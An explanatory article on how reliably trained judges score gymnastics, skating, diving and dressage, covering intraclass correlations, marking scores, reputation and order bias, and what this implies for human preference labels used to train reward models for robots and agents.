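# How reliably human judges score physical skill, and what that implies for feedback on AI behaviour

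## How is physical skill scored, and what would make a score reliable?

In judged sports, trained officials watch a performance and give it a numerical score. Gymnastics, figure skating and diving are the best known, and artistic swimming, dressage, ski jumping and the trick events of freestyle skiing and snowboarding are scored in much the same way. Researchers have studied the marks for decades, partly because many federations publish each judge's marks and because a few tenths of a point can decide an Olympic medal.

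Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now use a similar kind of judgement. Developers who train robots and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) ask people to pick the better of two attempts at a task, then use those choices to train the system or rank it against others. The usefulness of the choices depends on how reliably people judge performance, which researchers have measured in sport for far longer than in AI.

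In *Judging the Judges*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) described a scoring system common to the eight judged sports they compared. Each judge gives a mark on a closed scale, following written guidelines that cover the quality of execution and the penalties for mistakes. A fixed rule then combines the panel's marks into one.

### One routine, from performance to final mark

In artistic gymnastics, a routine's total score has two parts, set by separate panels of judges. The sport adopted this system after the 2004 Olympic Games. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) describes how it worked at the major championships from 2009 to 2017. Usually two judges set the difficulty score. They identify the elements the gymnast performed and credit each one using the Code of Points, a table that the sport's federation publishes and revises after every Olympics. The difficulty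 score has no upper limit. Five other judges set the execution score, each starting from 10.00 and deducting for errors.

Suppose the difficulty score is 5.8 and the five execution marks are 7.9, 8.1, 8.8, 7.8 and 8.0. The highest and lowest marks are dropped, the other three average 8.0, and adding the difficulty score gives a total of 13.8. If the gymnast ran over time, a penalty is subtracted from that total. When two gymnasts tie, the one with the higher execution score places first. This rule gave Aly Raisman of the United States the bronze medal on beam at the 2012 London Olympics over Catalina Ponor of Romania, who had the same total but a lower execution score.

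The five execution marks above come from the *Appendix to the Codes of Points* (2026), a rulebook of the international gymnastics federation (FIG). One judge's mark is 0.7 above the next highest, and the officials in charge must let it stand. The scoring system blocks an execution mark only when it is more than 2.00 points from another mark on the same panel. Otherwise, officials can step in only when a mark is impossible. For example, a routine with a fall cannot get a 9.2, because the fall alone is a 1.00 deduction. Another impossible mark is a 1.9 beside four marks near 8, where the judge has evidently typed in the deductions instead of the score.

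FIG is much stricter about difficulty. A supervisor works out the difficulty score separately and must enter it before seeing the judges' score. In apparatus finals, the system blocks the result if the judges' score is 0.10 or more above the supervisor's, or 0.50 or more below it. People who had no part in the original score then review the video. Gymnasts can also contest the difficulty score, as Joustra and colleagues note, but not the execution score. In effect, the sport treats difficulty as having a right answer that officials can look up, and execution as a matter of expert opinion. Most research on judging therefore concerns execution.

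### How skating and diving differ

A figure skating judge gives a dozen or more marks for one performance, whereas a gymnastics execution judge gives one. According to the International Skating Union (ISU), every jump, spin or other element has a base value, and each of up to nine judges gives it a grade of execution, which raises or lowers that value. The trimmed mean of the grades (their average without the extremes) is added to the base value, so a jump worth 5.9 points with a trimmed mean of +1.1 earns 7.0. The element scores add up to a technical total, and the judges separately mark the whole programme on several components of presentation, from 0.25 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The ISU also keeps adjusting the criteria. Slater reports in *ISU Tightens GOE rules and Refines Judging Criteria for 2026–27 Season* that it set tighter limits on grades of execution for that season.

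Under World Aquatics' *Competition Regulations* (2025), each judge gives a dive a single overall mark from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.0 means "good" and 8.5 to 9.5 means "very good". With seven judges, the secretaries cancel the two highest and two lowest marks, add the remaining three and multiply the sum by the dive's degree of difficulty. For example, marks of 8.0, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 7.0 leave three marks of 7.5, which add up to 22.5 and give 45.0 points on a dive of difficulty 2.0. The summary of amendments in World Aquatics' *New Competition Regulations* (2026) lists no change to this arithmetic.

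Because diving judges' marks are multiplied by the difficulty of the dive, the same judging error changes the score more on a harder dive. If all three counting judges are half a point too generous, the diver gains 3 points on a dive of difficulty 2.0 and 5.25 points on one of difficulty 3.5. In gymnastics, where difficulty is added to execution, an extra tenth for execution raises the score by a tenth whatever the gymnast attempted. World Aquatics instructs its judges to disregard difficulty when they mark a dive, but it also gives them considerable discretion. For a pike position with bent knees, a judge deducts between half a point and 2 points, "according to their opinion".

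### Four ways to be right or wrong

Heiniger and Mercier call every mark a subjective approximation of the actual performance level, and they observe that judges on a panel rarely agree. Researchers calculate a judge's error by subtracting a control score, the best available estimate of the correct mark, from the judge's mark. Heiniger and Mercier use the panel's median as the control score, which one extreme mark cannot change much. They consider video analysis after the competition more accurate, but had no access to it. For the beam routine, the median is 8.0, so the five errors are −0.1, +0.1, +0.8, −0.2 and 0.

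A weakness of this method is that the median comes from the same judges whose accuracy is in question. If all five miss the same fault, the median is wrong too, and every judge's error looks small. This table uses invented marks to show what different kinds of failure would look like if the correct score were known, which it never is in a real competition.

| Routine | Correct score | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judges D, E and F (each) |
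|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 8.0 |

Judge A always scores routines 0.3 too low. A would never give the same score as an accurate colleague, but still ranks all four routines correctly. For deciding a winner, inter-judge reliability means how consistently different judges distinguish better from worse among the same performances. A's harshness doesn't change who wins medals as long as A marks every gymnast. It matters if A marks only half of them, or if a gymnast needs a fixed score to qualify.

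Judge B's scores are also always 0.3 off, but sometimes too high and sometimes too low. As a result, B wrongly ranks routine 1 above routine 2 and routine 3 above routine 4. If these errors are random, they will differ on another day, and averaging over more marks or more judges will reduce them.

Judge C gives the correct score to routines 2 and 4 but adds 0.4 to routines 1 and 3, whose gymnasts train at a famous club. This is bias, an error that goes in the same direction whenever some irrelevant feature is present. C's ranking is identical to B's, so nobody could tell the two judges apart from the rankings at this one competition. The difference would show up over a season, because C's errors would recur whenever gymnasts from the famous club competed, and adding more marks from judges like C would not remove them.

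Judges D, E and F agree to the tenth of a point but rank the routines in exactly the reverse of the correct order. This could happen if all three reward the height of the jumps and the highest jumps came in the untidiest routines. Their marks lack validity, meaning that they do not measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Comparing the three judges with each other would never reveal the problem. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a slow video review by people who apply the written deductions one at a time.

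### The intraclass correlation

Studies of judging usually report reliability as an intraclass correlation, or ICC. Heiniger and Mercier trace the technique to a 1979 paper by Shrout and Fleiss, and list later studies that applied it to figure skating and to artistic and rhythmic gymnastics. The ICC is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between performances, variance being the square of the standard deviation. For a single judge it is

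$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{performances}}}{V_{\text{performances}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

and for the average of *k* judges whose errors are independent, the error variance in the denominator shrinks to $V_{\text{error}}/k$. A value of 1 means that the marks contain no error at all, and a value of 0 means that they contain nothing else.

Real competitions supply the first ingredient. Joustra and colleagues report the spread of execution scores in championship finals from 2013 to 2016: a standard deviation of 0.62 on the women's beam and 0.26 on the men's rings. Beam scores vary more, they suggest, because a gymnast can lose balance there and take a large deduction. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that one judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on both apparatus. On beam the ICC is 0.384 / (0.384 + 0.040), or 0.91. On rings it is 0.068 / (0.068 + 0.040), or 0.63. Averaging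 five such judges raises the figures to 0.98 and 0.89. (The published scores are themselves panel averages with a little error left in them, so all four values are slightly flattering.)

The judge in this example is equally accurate on both apparatus. The ICC is lower on rings only because the gymnasts differ less there. An ICC therefore depends on the performances as well as the judges, and a high value from a mixed field of strong and weak gymnasts is poor evidence that the same judges could tell eight finalists apart.

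Versions of the statistic also differ in whether constant harshness counts as error. For Judge A paired with a judge who gave all the correct scores, the consistency version is 1 and the absolute-agreement version is 0.77. Judges D, E and F would get 1 on either version.

### From choices to a reward model

In AI research, people usually judge skill by choosing between two performances. A robot or agent trained by reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, so somebody has to specify the reward. For many tasks this is hard, because a goal like "folds the towel neatly" is difficult to write as a formula. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard solution, which is to learn the reward from people's comparisons.

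Raters compare segments of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states (where the robot's joints and the objects around it are) and actions (what the robot does next). A rater sees two segments of equal length and records a preference label, marking one as better or both as equally good. A reward model, typically a neural network, then has to assign a reward to every step so that the better segments have higher totals.

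The link between totals and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the model's rewards add up to $R_1$ over the first segment and $R_2$ over the second, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1/\tau}}{e^{R_1/\tau} + e^{R_2/\tau}}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply choices follow rewards. With τ at 1, equal totals give a probability of 0.50, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The formula thus allows for raters who sometimes pick the worse segment, and expects them to do so mostly when the two are close.

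For each label, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores the first segment one point higher than the second, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater agrees and 1.31 when the rater picks the second. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all labels. In Yang and colleagues' version, a label of "equally good" adds nothing to the penalty, so the model learns nothing from it.

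Once the model fits the labels, developers use it to score a much larger set of trajectories that no person has compared, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot on those scores. Collecting people's choices is expensive, so a small number of them determine a lot of behaviour. Fitting rewards to those choices can also introduce errors of its own. Yang and colleagues compared the fitted rewards with the true ones for a simulated two-legged walker that had to run or flip. They found a large mismatch, with the fitted values bunched towards the middle of the range.

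Suppose the invented judges act as raters and choose the better routine in each of the six pairs that four routines make. Judge A would choose correctly in all six, because the formula depends only on the difference between two totals, so A's constant offset of 0.3 cancels out. B and C would give identical labels and get four right. D, E and F would agree with each other but be wrong in all six, and a reward model that fitted their labels would score the worst routine highest.

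We can learn about preference labels from sports judging because the two tasks are so similar for the person doing them. In both, a person watches a few seconds or minutes of fast movement, notices some faults and misses others, weighs them against what went well, and reduces all of this to a number or a choice. In sport, many people also mark the same performance, which is what a study of such judgements needs most. Heiniger and Mercier's data include 19,111 dives with seven marks each, and 228,420 marks for 5,076 figure skating performances.

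## How closely do trained judges agree, and where do they err most?

Judges at large gymnastics competitions usually agree closely about which routines were better. In most of the sessions researchers have analysed, real differences between the gymnasts account for more than three quarters of the variance in a single judge's execution marks and more than nine tenths in the panel's average. Agreement is much weaker in some finals, on mediocre routines and on artistic criteria. Judges who agree closely may still have missed some of what happened.

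### Reliability at real competitions

Much of the evidence comes from researchers at the University of Ljubljana, who took judges' marks from the official books of results. *Reliability and Validity of Judging in Men's Artistic Gymnastics at the 2009 University Games* (Leskošek, Čuk and colleagues) analyses the men's competition in Belgrade. *Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent at Major Competitions…* (Bučar Pajek, Čuk and colleagues, 2013) compares the women's competition there with the 2011 European Championships in Berlin. *Reliability and agreement in technical and artistic scores during real-time judging* (León-Prados and Jemni, 2021) covers two European events in acrobatic gymnastics, in which pairs and groups perform together. The ranges in this table run from the worst session and apparatus to the best.

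| Competition | Judges per routine | ICC, one judge | ICC, panel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| University Games 2009, men | 4 (6 in apparatus finals) | 0.62–0.95 | 0.91–0.99 |
| University Games 2009, women | at least 4 | 0.30–0.97 | 0.71–0.99 (alpha) |
| European Championships 2011, women | 6 | 0.57–0.95 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Two European acrobatic events | 4 | not given | 0.88–0.97 |

Alpha is Cronbach's alpha, a related index that ignores constant harshness.

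The disagreements are small in points but large enough to decide medals. In the women's apparatus finals, a typical judge's marks differed from the final execution score by an average of 0.13 in Berlin and 0.16 in Belgrade. The least accurate judge in the women's competition at Belgrade, on beam, was off by 0.34 on average.

In a final with only eight gymnasts, a measure of agreement between judges can depend on a single performance. On the men's high bar in Belgrade, one finalist received marks of 7.1 and 6.5 from the first two judges, while most of the others scored around 8.6. With this gymnast included, the two judges' marks correlated at 0.95 and the panel's ICC was 0.98. When Leskošek and colleagues left him out, the correlation fell to −0.33 and the ICC to 0.63. The judges agreed that his routine was bad but agreed much less about the other seven.

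Some judges were also consistently harsher than their colleagues. In that high bar final, one judge's marks averaged 0.19 below the final score. Over the 91 rings routines in qualification, another judge's marks averaged 0.26 below. *Bias of Judging in Men's Artistic Gymnastics at the European Championship 2011* (2012) reports smaller biases for the men's events in Berlin two years later. Most judges had a bias of less than 0.1 in either direction, and a few had one of more than 0.2.

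### Why agreement looks worse in a close final

On the women's vault in Belgrade, the ICC for one judge was 0.79 in qualification but only 0.30 in the final. On floor it fell from 0.83 to 0.47. The finalists were much closer in ability than the whole field, so these drops may not mean that the judging got worse. Execution scores on vault had a standard deviation of 0.42 in qualification and 0.14 in the final.

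Holding the judges' error constant shows how much of the drop in ICC comes from the smaller differences between gymnasts in the final. In qualification, the variance between vaults was 0.42², or 0.1764, so an ICC of 0.79 implies that the variance of one judge's errors was about 0.0469, a standard deviation of 0.22. In the final, the variance between vaults was 0.14², or 0.0196. With the same error, the ICC should be 0.0196 / (0.0196 + 0.0469), or 0.29. The same calculation for floor gives 0.45.

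| Session | Spread of scores | Judging error, held fixed | ICC calculated | ICC observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault, qualification | 0.42 | 0.22 | – | 0.79 |
| Vault, final | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Floor, qualification | 0.49 | 0.22 | – | 0.83 |
| Floor, final | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The judges in the finals were therefore about as accurate as those in qualification. They may have been slightly better, because the published scores contain some judging error. Correcting for that error would lower the calculated values to roughly 0.2 and 0.4.

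Ranking the finalists is still difficult. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.22, a single judge will put two vaulters in the right order about 90% of the time when they are 0.4 apart, but only about 63% of the time when they are 0.1 apart, which is not far above chance. An earlier analysis of the women's marks from Belgrade, *Reliability and validity of judging in women's artistic gymnastics at University Games 2009* (2012), recommends special care with sessions in which the competitors differ so little.

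A narrow spread of scores doesn't explain every low ICC. In Berlin, the women's floor scores varied about as much in the final as in qualification (0.58 and 0.59), yet the ICC fell from 0.84 to 0.75. Bučar Pajek and colleagues found that one judge's marks in that final correlated poorly with those of several others.

Judging failed more generally at the 2013 World Championships in rhythmic gymnastics, where four judges each gave a separate difficulty score. *Judging in Rhythmic Gymnastics at Different Levels of Performance* (Leandro, Ávila-Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) compared the top, middle and bottom 24 gymnasts on each apparatus. For hoop, ball and ribbon, the ICC for one judge was 0.70 to 0.76 in the top group and 0.33 to 0.47 in the middle group. Scores varied about as much in both groups, so the lower ICCs in the middle group reflect less accurate judging.

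In the bottom group the ICC rose again, to between 0.80 and 0.91, and Leandro and colleagues considered the judging of these gymnasts satisfactory. But the scores in this group also varied more than twice as much as those in either of the others. The spreads and ICCs imply a typical judging error of about 0.3 for the top group and between 0.4 and 0.6 for both of the others. Judges were therefore about as inaccurate on the weakest routines as on the middling ones, and the ICC was higher for the weakest gymnasts because they differed more from each other.

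### Scoring one judge

An ICC describes a whole panel judging a particular field of gymnasts. FIG wanted to measure each judge individually so that it could give judges feedback and send the best ones to the Olympics. Heiniger and Mercier designed the marking score for this purpose, using data from 21 competitions from 2013 to 2016. The data include 78,696 marks for artistic gymnastics alone.

The control score was the median of all the execution marks they had, including marks from later video reviews where FIG could supply them. They grouped the performances by control score and calculated how widely the judging errors varied within each group. The spread depended heavily on how good the routine was, so they fitted a curve to it:

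$$\hat{\sigma}_d(c) = \max\left(\alpha_d + \beta_d\, e^{\gamma_d c},\; 0.05\right)$$

Here *c* is the control score, *d* is the apparatus, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The minimum of 0.05 stops the expected spread from falling to zero for near-perfect routines. For artistic gymnastics as a whole, the curve was typically within 0.015 points of the measured spread, compared with 0.1 points for the smallest deduction a judge can make.

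The marking score for a single mark *s* is the judging error divided by the spread expected for a routine of that quality:

$$m = \frac{s - c}{\hat{\sigma}_d(c)}$$

A judge's overall marking score combines the values from *n* performances:

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} m_p^2}$$

A perfect judge has an overall score of 0, and a judge whose errors always equal the expected spread has a score of 1. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the score more than several small ones.

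Suppose a judge marks three routines. The expected spreads below are invented, but like those in the real data, they shrink as the routines get better.

| Routine | Control score | Expected spread | Judge's mark | Judging error | Marking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.10 | 9.4 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 7.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.40 | 6.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

The judge's overall marking score is the square root of (4 + 0.25 + 1) / 3, or 1.32, which is worse than average. The judge's largest error, 0.4 points on routine 3, is ordinary for a routine that poor. The 0.2-point error on routine 1 counts twice as much because judges are rarely that far off on an excellent routine.

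Heiniger and Mercier also use the marking score to flag suspicious marks. They flag an error if it is more than 0.1 and exceeds twice the expected spread multiplied by the judge's own overall score. For the judge above, the limit on routine 1 is 2 × 0.10 × 1.32, or 0.26, so the error of 0.2 is not flagged. For a more precise judge with an overall score of 0.7, the limit would be 0.14 and the same error would be flagged. The rule allows erratic judges larger errors because it is meant to catch judges who are less accurate than they usually are, for example when a compatriot is competing. It flags about 5% of marks.

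FIG used to check whether judges ranked the gymnasts in the right order. Heiniger and Mercier advised against this after simulating 1,000 equally skilled judges in the men's floor final of the 2016 Olympics. Depending on how they weighted ranking mistakes, the result either duplicated the marking score or depended largely on luck. A good judge could do badly by making one small error between two close gymnasts. FIG also objected that a judge who ranks everybody correctly but is always too generous is not applying the Code of Points.

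### Which performances are hardest to judge

Judges make larger errors on pommel horse than on vault. According to Heiniger and Mercier, FIG thinks it highly unlikely that the pommel horse judges are less competent, so the routines must be harder to judge. In the men's qualification in Belgrade, the standard deviation of a judge's errors was likewise higher on pommel horse (0.24 to 0.38) than on vault (0.14 to 0.16). But the ICC for one judge was also higher on pommel horse (0.87 against 0.77), because the gymnasts' scores varied two and a half times as much there. Comparing only the ICCs would therefore make vault look harder to judge.

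For this reason Heiniger and Mercier fitted a separate curve for each apparatus, so a marking score of 1 indicates an average judge on either. They also found that tumbling is much harder to judge than individual trampoline, and that rhythmic group routines are harder to judge than individual ones.

Heiniger and Mercier also found that some judges were significantly better than others, even though most of the judges in their data held FIG's highest licence. In artistic gymnastics, female judges' marking scores were about 15% better than male judges'. This may be partly because male judges have to learn six apparatus instead of four and receive less training. But there was also a smaller gap in trampoline, where male and female judges have the same training and judge the same routines.

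In the men's parallel bars final in Belgrade, the least consistent judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.36, compared with 0.14 for the most consistent judge, a ratio of 2.6. But the final had only eight routines, so luck could explain much of that gap. In qualification, where the judges marked around 90 routines or more on each apparatus, the largest such ratio between two judges on the same panel was 1.6. One final is therefore not enough evidence to claim that some judges are two or three times as accurate as their colleagues.

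The quality of the routine makes a bigger difference. In all the gymnastics disciplines, judges agree most about the best performances, and officials already allow for this. León-Prados and Ramos's *An Efficient Method to Evaluate and Enhance Sport Judges' Performance During Competition* lists the tolerated deviations of an acrobatic gymnastics judge's score from the control score. The limit is 0.1 for a routine worth at least 9.5, and it widens in steps to 1.0 for a routine worth less than 5.

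Heiniger and Mercier extended their analysis to eight sports and found that judges disagreed most about mediocre performances in all of them except dressage. In diving, trampoline and snowboarding, judges also agreed about the very worst performances, such as a run that ends in a fall. A graph of judging error against quality is therefore shaped like an arch, low at both ends and high in the middle. Gymnasts and artistic swimmers seldom receive marks from the lower half of the scale, so the graphs for their sports show little or none of the arch's left side.

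Aerials, an event in which freestyle skiers jump and somersault, shows both patterns. Judges can mark the air, form and landing of a jump separately. Skiers often fall, so landing marks cover the whole scale and their errors form the full arch. Air and form marks are rarely low, and their errors look more like those in gymnastics. Heiniger and Mercier suggest that excellent and terrible performances are easy to judge because they offer fewer opportunities for error. An excellent performance has few faults to deduct points for, and a terrible one may have ended before there was much to evaluate.

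### Dressage and beam artistry

In dressage, a rider guides a horse through a series of movements while judges watch from several positions around the arena. The judges agree most about average performances and disagree more as performances approach perfection, a pattern Heiniger and Mercier call extraordinary. It appears at every level of competition in their data and at every judging position, so a few weak events or one badly placed judge can't explain it.

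Their simplest explanation is that judges have different ideas of what makes a performance better than average. The guidelines may be too vague, or the judges may be unable or unwilling to apply them. Analysts in the sport told them that the pattern also appears in the marks for single movements. For example, judges disagree about what a 9.0 pirouette looks like, and such disagreements add up over a whole test. In response, the sport's federation was considering more precise rules and more training.

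Women's gymnastics had a similar problem with artistry on the beam. At the 2011 World Championships, execution judges could deduct up to 0.8 for artistic faults, but the Code of Points did not clearly define artistry. For *The Judging of Artistry Components in Female Gymnastics*, Bučar Pajek, Kovač and colleagues obtained the forms on which five judges recorded these deductions for 194 gymnasts. The average correlation between two judges' deductions was 0.60 for artistry and 0.73 for the rest of execution. These two figures are comparable because the same judges were watching the same routines. Both are rank correlations, which tend to be lower than ordinary ones, so they are not directly comparable with the values above 0.8 that are common elsewhere in gymnastics.

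The judges also differed in how much they deducted. The strictest took off an average of 0.39 for artistry and the most lenient 0.18. Under "sureness of performance", one judge gave the maximum deduction of 0.3 to 158 of the 194 gymnasts and another gave it to 9. Three judges never deducted for inappropriate gestures or facial expressions, a fourth penalised nine gymnasts, and the fifth penalised one, who was not among the nine. Some judges added up their own deductions wrongly.

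Artistic criteria do not always produce the pattern seen in dressage. Heiniger and Mercier were surprised that artistry judges in acrobatic and aerobic gymnastics agreed more as performances improved, almost exactly as execution judges did. At the European Championships that León-Prados and Jemni studied, artistic scores in qualification varied more between judges than execution scores did. But each panel's artistic score correlated with the expert control score at between 0.86 and 0.90, about as well as its execution score did. Judges can apparently reach a reasonable consensus about artistry, at least when the rules explain what to look for. The Code of Points that took effect in 2013 defined artistry on the beam better, and Bučar Pajek and colleagues expected this to make marks more consistent.

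### What judges miss

Expert judges overlook many faults. In *Judging the judges' performance in rhythmic gymnastics*, Flessas, Mylonas and colleagues (2014) showed 10 international, 10 national and 10 novice judges two videos of the Greek national team, each of a routine with five gymnasts performing together. The international judges did best, but even the best of them reported only about 40% of the true errors. Five gymnasts moving at once are unusually hard to judge, and a judge watching only one would probably miss less.

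Judges could agree most about the best routines simply because those routines have fewer faults to miss. Suppose that every fault carries a deduction of 0.1 and that each judge independently has a 40% chance of noticing each one. For a routine with 10 faults, the judges deduct 0.4 on average, and their marks have a standard deviation of 0.15. For a routine with 40 faults, they deduct 1.6 on average, and the standard deviation is 0.31. The variance is proportional to the number of faults, so it falls in a straight line as the marks rise. Heiniger and Mercier found nearly this pattern in artistic gymnastics, though the variance didn't quite reach zero for the best routines. The model is only rough, because real faults differ in size and in how visible they are.

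Judges miss faults partly because they have so little time. A vault takes less than five seconds, and the gymnast's hands are on the apparatus for about a fifth of a second. Bučar Pajek and colleagues note that a judge must consider up to 22 possible deductions in that time. They suspect that judges fill in some of what they miss from previous experience, which would add to their disagreement.

Judges also have to write, which may cause novices to miss errors. Bučar Pajek and colleagues cite earlier research in which novices spent more time than experts looking at the scoring paper and less time watching the gymnast. The eye-tracking data of Flessas and colleagues fit this explanation less well, because their novices watched the video for longer than the other judges and still found fewer errors. The international judges did better and could detect a fault without looking straight at it,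 so the ability to recognise faults seems to matter more than how long a judge looks.

Even experienced judges make more errors when they have a bad viewing angle. In *Judging the cross on rings*, 40 gymnastics judges and 40 lay people looked at photographs of a gymnast hanging from the rings with both arms stretched out sideways, and estimated how many degrees the arms were from horizontal. The photographs showed the same moment from different viewpoints. Half of the participants also had to judge how long each picture stayed on the screen. The judges were much more accurate than the lay people, and the extra task did not affect them. But their error rate rose the further the camera was from a frontal view. A judge who sits to one side of the rings has the same problem, and the official rules cannot correct for it.

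Researchers disagree about whether judges score a skill better if they have done it themselves. In *Gymnastic judges benefit from their own motor experience as gymnasts* (2012), 58 judges rated videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the beam, and those who could do the skill themselves judged it better. In a later experiment, *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, judges with a higher licence were more accurate and looked at the gymnast more often, especially at the head and arms. Judges who could do the skill had similar eye movements but were no more accurate than those who couldn't.

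Practical experience does not replace training as a judge. In *Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, 23 judges and 23 lay people who had done gymnastics rated handsprings on vault, and the lay people gave lower scores on average. The safest conclusion is that training in judging helps, but it is uncertain whether having been a gymnast does.

### When the whole panel is wrong

Judges who miss faults can also agree closely on a score that is wrong. In the example above, where each fault costs 0.1 and judges notice 40% of them, the correct scores for the two routines are 9.0 and 6.0, but the panel's medians would be close to 9.6 and 8.4. On the second routine, every judge's score would be more than a point too high, yet most would be within a few tenths of the median. A judge who noticed all 40 faults would have by far the worst marking score.

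Gymnasts would still finish in the right order if judges missed the same share of faults in every routine, but the order can change when some faults are easier to see than others. A gymnast who bends an arm in full view of the panel then loses more points than one who makes the same mistake on the far side of the apparatus. Judges who sit close together are likely to miss the same faults.

Heiniger and Mercier acknowledge that a judge with a bad marking score for one event may have been accurate on a panel where the others were wrong, and they recommend a video review to settle such cases. But these reviews have faults too. FIG's technical committees used two to seven reviewers, who sometimes averaged their scores and sometimes agreed on one through discussion. Reviewers could also know the judges' marks, and some might be friends with the judges.

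León-Prados and Ramos used a stricter procedure at four acrobatic competitions with 76 judges. Three senior officials scored each routine, and if their scores were too far apart, they had to score it again from video. The researchers called the average of these scores the "true score", but they admit that the officials might also be wrong. A second panel with the same training and rules can correct a lapse of attention, but it may well miss the same things as the first.

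Ratings of surgeons can be checked against an independent result, whether their patients develop complications, whereas gymnastics has no result apart from the score. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for one video each of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least 10 other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The researchers then compared the average ratings with the records of more than 10,000 patients. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter.

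That is good evidence that what experts see in a video is related to how patients fare. The study is small, with only five surgeons in each quarter, and the surgeons chose which operation to submit. It also used the average of ten or more ratings, and a single colleague's rating would predict complications less well. The surgeons were also easier to tell apart than the finalists in a vault competition, since their average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8, more than half of the scale.

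## Do reputation and nationality change the score?

The surgeons who rated their Michigan colleagues did not know who was operating, but sports judges nearly always know who the athlete is, which country they represent and how well they usually do. Experiments show that what a judge knows or expects can change the mark for an identical performance, an effect called reputation bias. Competition records also show that judges in many sports give athletes from their own country higher marks than the rest of the panel does, which is called national bias. Researchers have measured national bias quite precisely, but they know much less about how large reputation bias is at a real competition.

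### Known and unknown skaters

In *The name game*, Findlay (2001) had figure skating judges watch the short programmes of 14 women. Some judges knew a given skater and others did not, so each performance received marks from both groups. Under the rules of the time, each judge gave one mark for technical merit and one for artistic impression, which together determined the skater's rank. Findlay also asked the judges to identify each element and list their deductions, which made it possible to separate what they noticed from how much they thought it was worth.

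Judges ranked skaters higher on average when they knew them (t = 2.43, p < 0.05), and both marks were higher too. But deductions did not differ significantly, and judges identified a skater's elements about as accurately whether or not they knew her. Findlay concluded that reputation affects how judges evaluate a performance but not what they perceive.

The second half of that conclusion is less secure, because a study of 14 skaters could easily miss a small difference in deductions. Judges who know a skater may also differ from the other judges in other ways. For example, they may come from her region and prefer the style its coaches teach.

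### The gymnast who goes last

In team gymnastics, coaches traditionally send out their weakest gymnast first and their best last, so a judge can guess how good a routine will be before it starts. According to Sports Illustrated's *a gymnastics critic says the later you perform the better you score* (1984), Scheer and Ansorge of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln found that scores rise as a meet goes on and that a gymnast's place within the team influences the judges.

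In one experiment from this period, ten certified judges scored videotapes of a 1977 American college championship twice, 48 hours apart. Between the sessions, the researchers re-edited the tapes so that each team's first and fifth gymnasts changed places. Forty gymnasts therefore received marks in both positions for the same routine. The judges gave these routines significantly higher marks when the tape showed them fifth rather than first.

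*Expectation biases in gymnastics judging* (Plessner, 1999) tested 48 judges on videotaped routines from a men's team competition, with the target routines placed either first or fifth. Whether position significantly affected the scores depended on how difficult the judging task was. Where it did, judges had perceived some elements differently and had also relied on mental shortcuts to arrive at a mark.

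Plessner found a change in perception, but Findlay did not. This may be because expectations matter most when a judge has not seen an element clearly, as Bučar Pajek and colleagues suspected about vault. The elements of a skating programme may have been easier to identify than those in Plessner's harder routines.

Expectation may not explain the whole effect of team order. Moving a routine from first to fifth also changes what the judge has just watched, and an upward drift in marks over the session would favour the fifth gymnast even if the judge did not expect a better routine.

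### What a judge remembers from the warm-up

Judges may also have seen a gymnast perform the same moves earlier, in training or in the warm-up. *Effects of Prior Processing on Judging Gymnastics* (Ste-Marie, 1989) tested whether this affects their accuracy. Ste-Marie filmed gymnasts performing each move in two versions, one perfect and one with a single form error. Twelve expert and twelve novice judges watched 80 short clips and reported whether each contained an error. About two minutes later, they did the same for another 64 clips. Some were identical to clips from the first round, some showed the other version of a move already seen, and some showed new moves.

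In a second experiment, Ste-Marie told 15 other judges about these results beforehand and asked them not to let their earlier decisions influence the later ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the second round of each experiment.

| Move in the second round | No warning (24 judges) | Warning (15 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Same version as before | 78.7% | 71.2% |
| New move | 75.4% | 68.2% |
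| Other version of a move seen before | 72.1% | 66.2% |

Without a warning, judges were significantly less accurate when a move had changed than when it had not. Experts detected more errors than novices (73% versus 59%), but memory affected both groups to a similar degree.

Even if all ten moves in a routine had changed since the warm-up, a difference of 6.6 percentage points would add only about two thirds of a wrong decision on average. At 0.1 points for a small error, that is less than a tenth of a point. The effect would rarely matter in qualification but could decide a close final.

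Ste-Marie and Lee (1991) concluded from the experiments, in *Prior Processing Effects on Gymnastic Judging*, that the warning reduced the effect without eliminating it. The evidence is weak both that the effect shrank and that some of it remained. The difference between unchanged and changed moves fell only from 6.6 to 5.0 points, and with so few judges the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The second experiment also changed the procedure by requiring judges to say after each clip whether they had seen it before. Judges who noticed that a move had changed were no more accurate about the error than those who did not, so awareness may not protect judges much.

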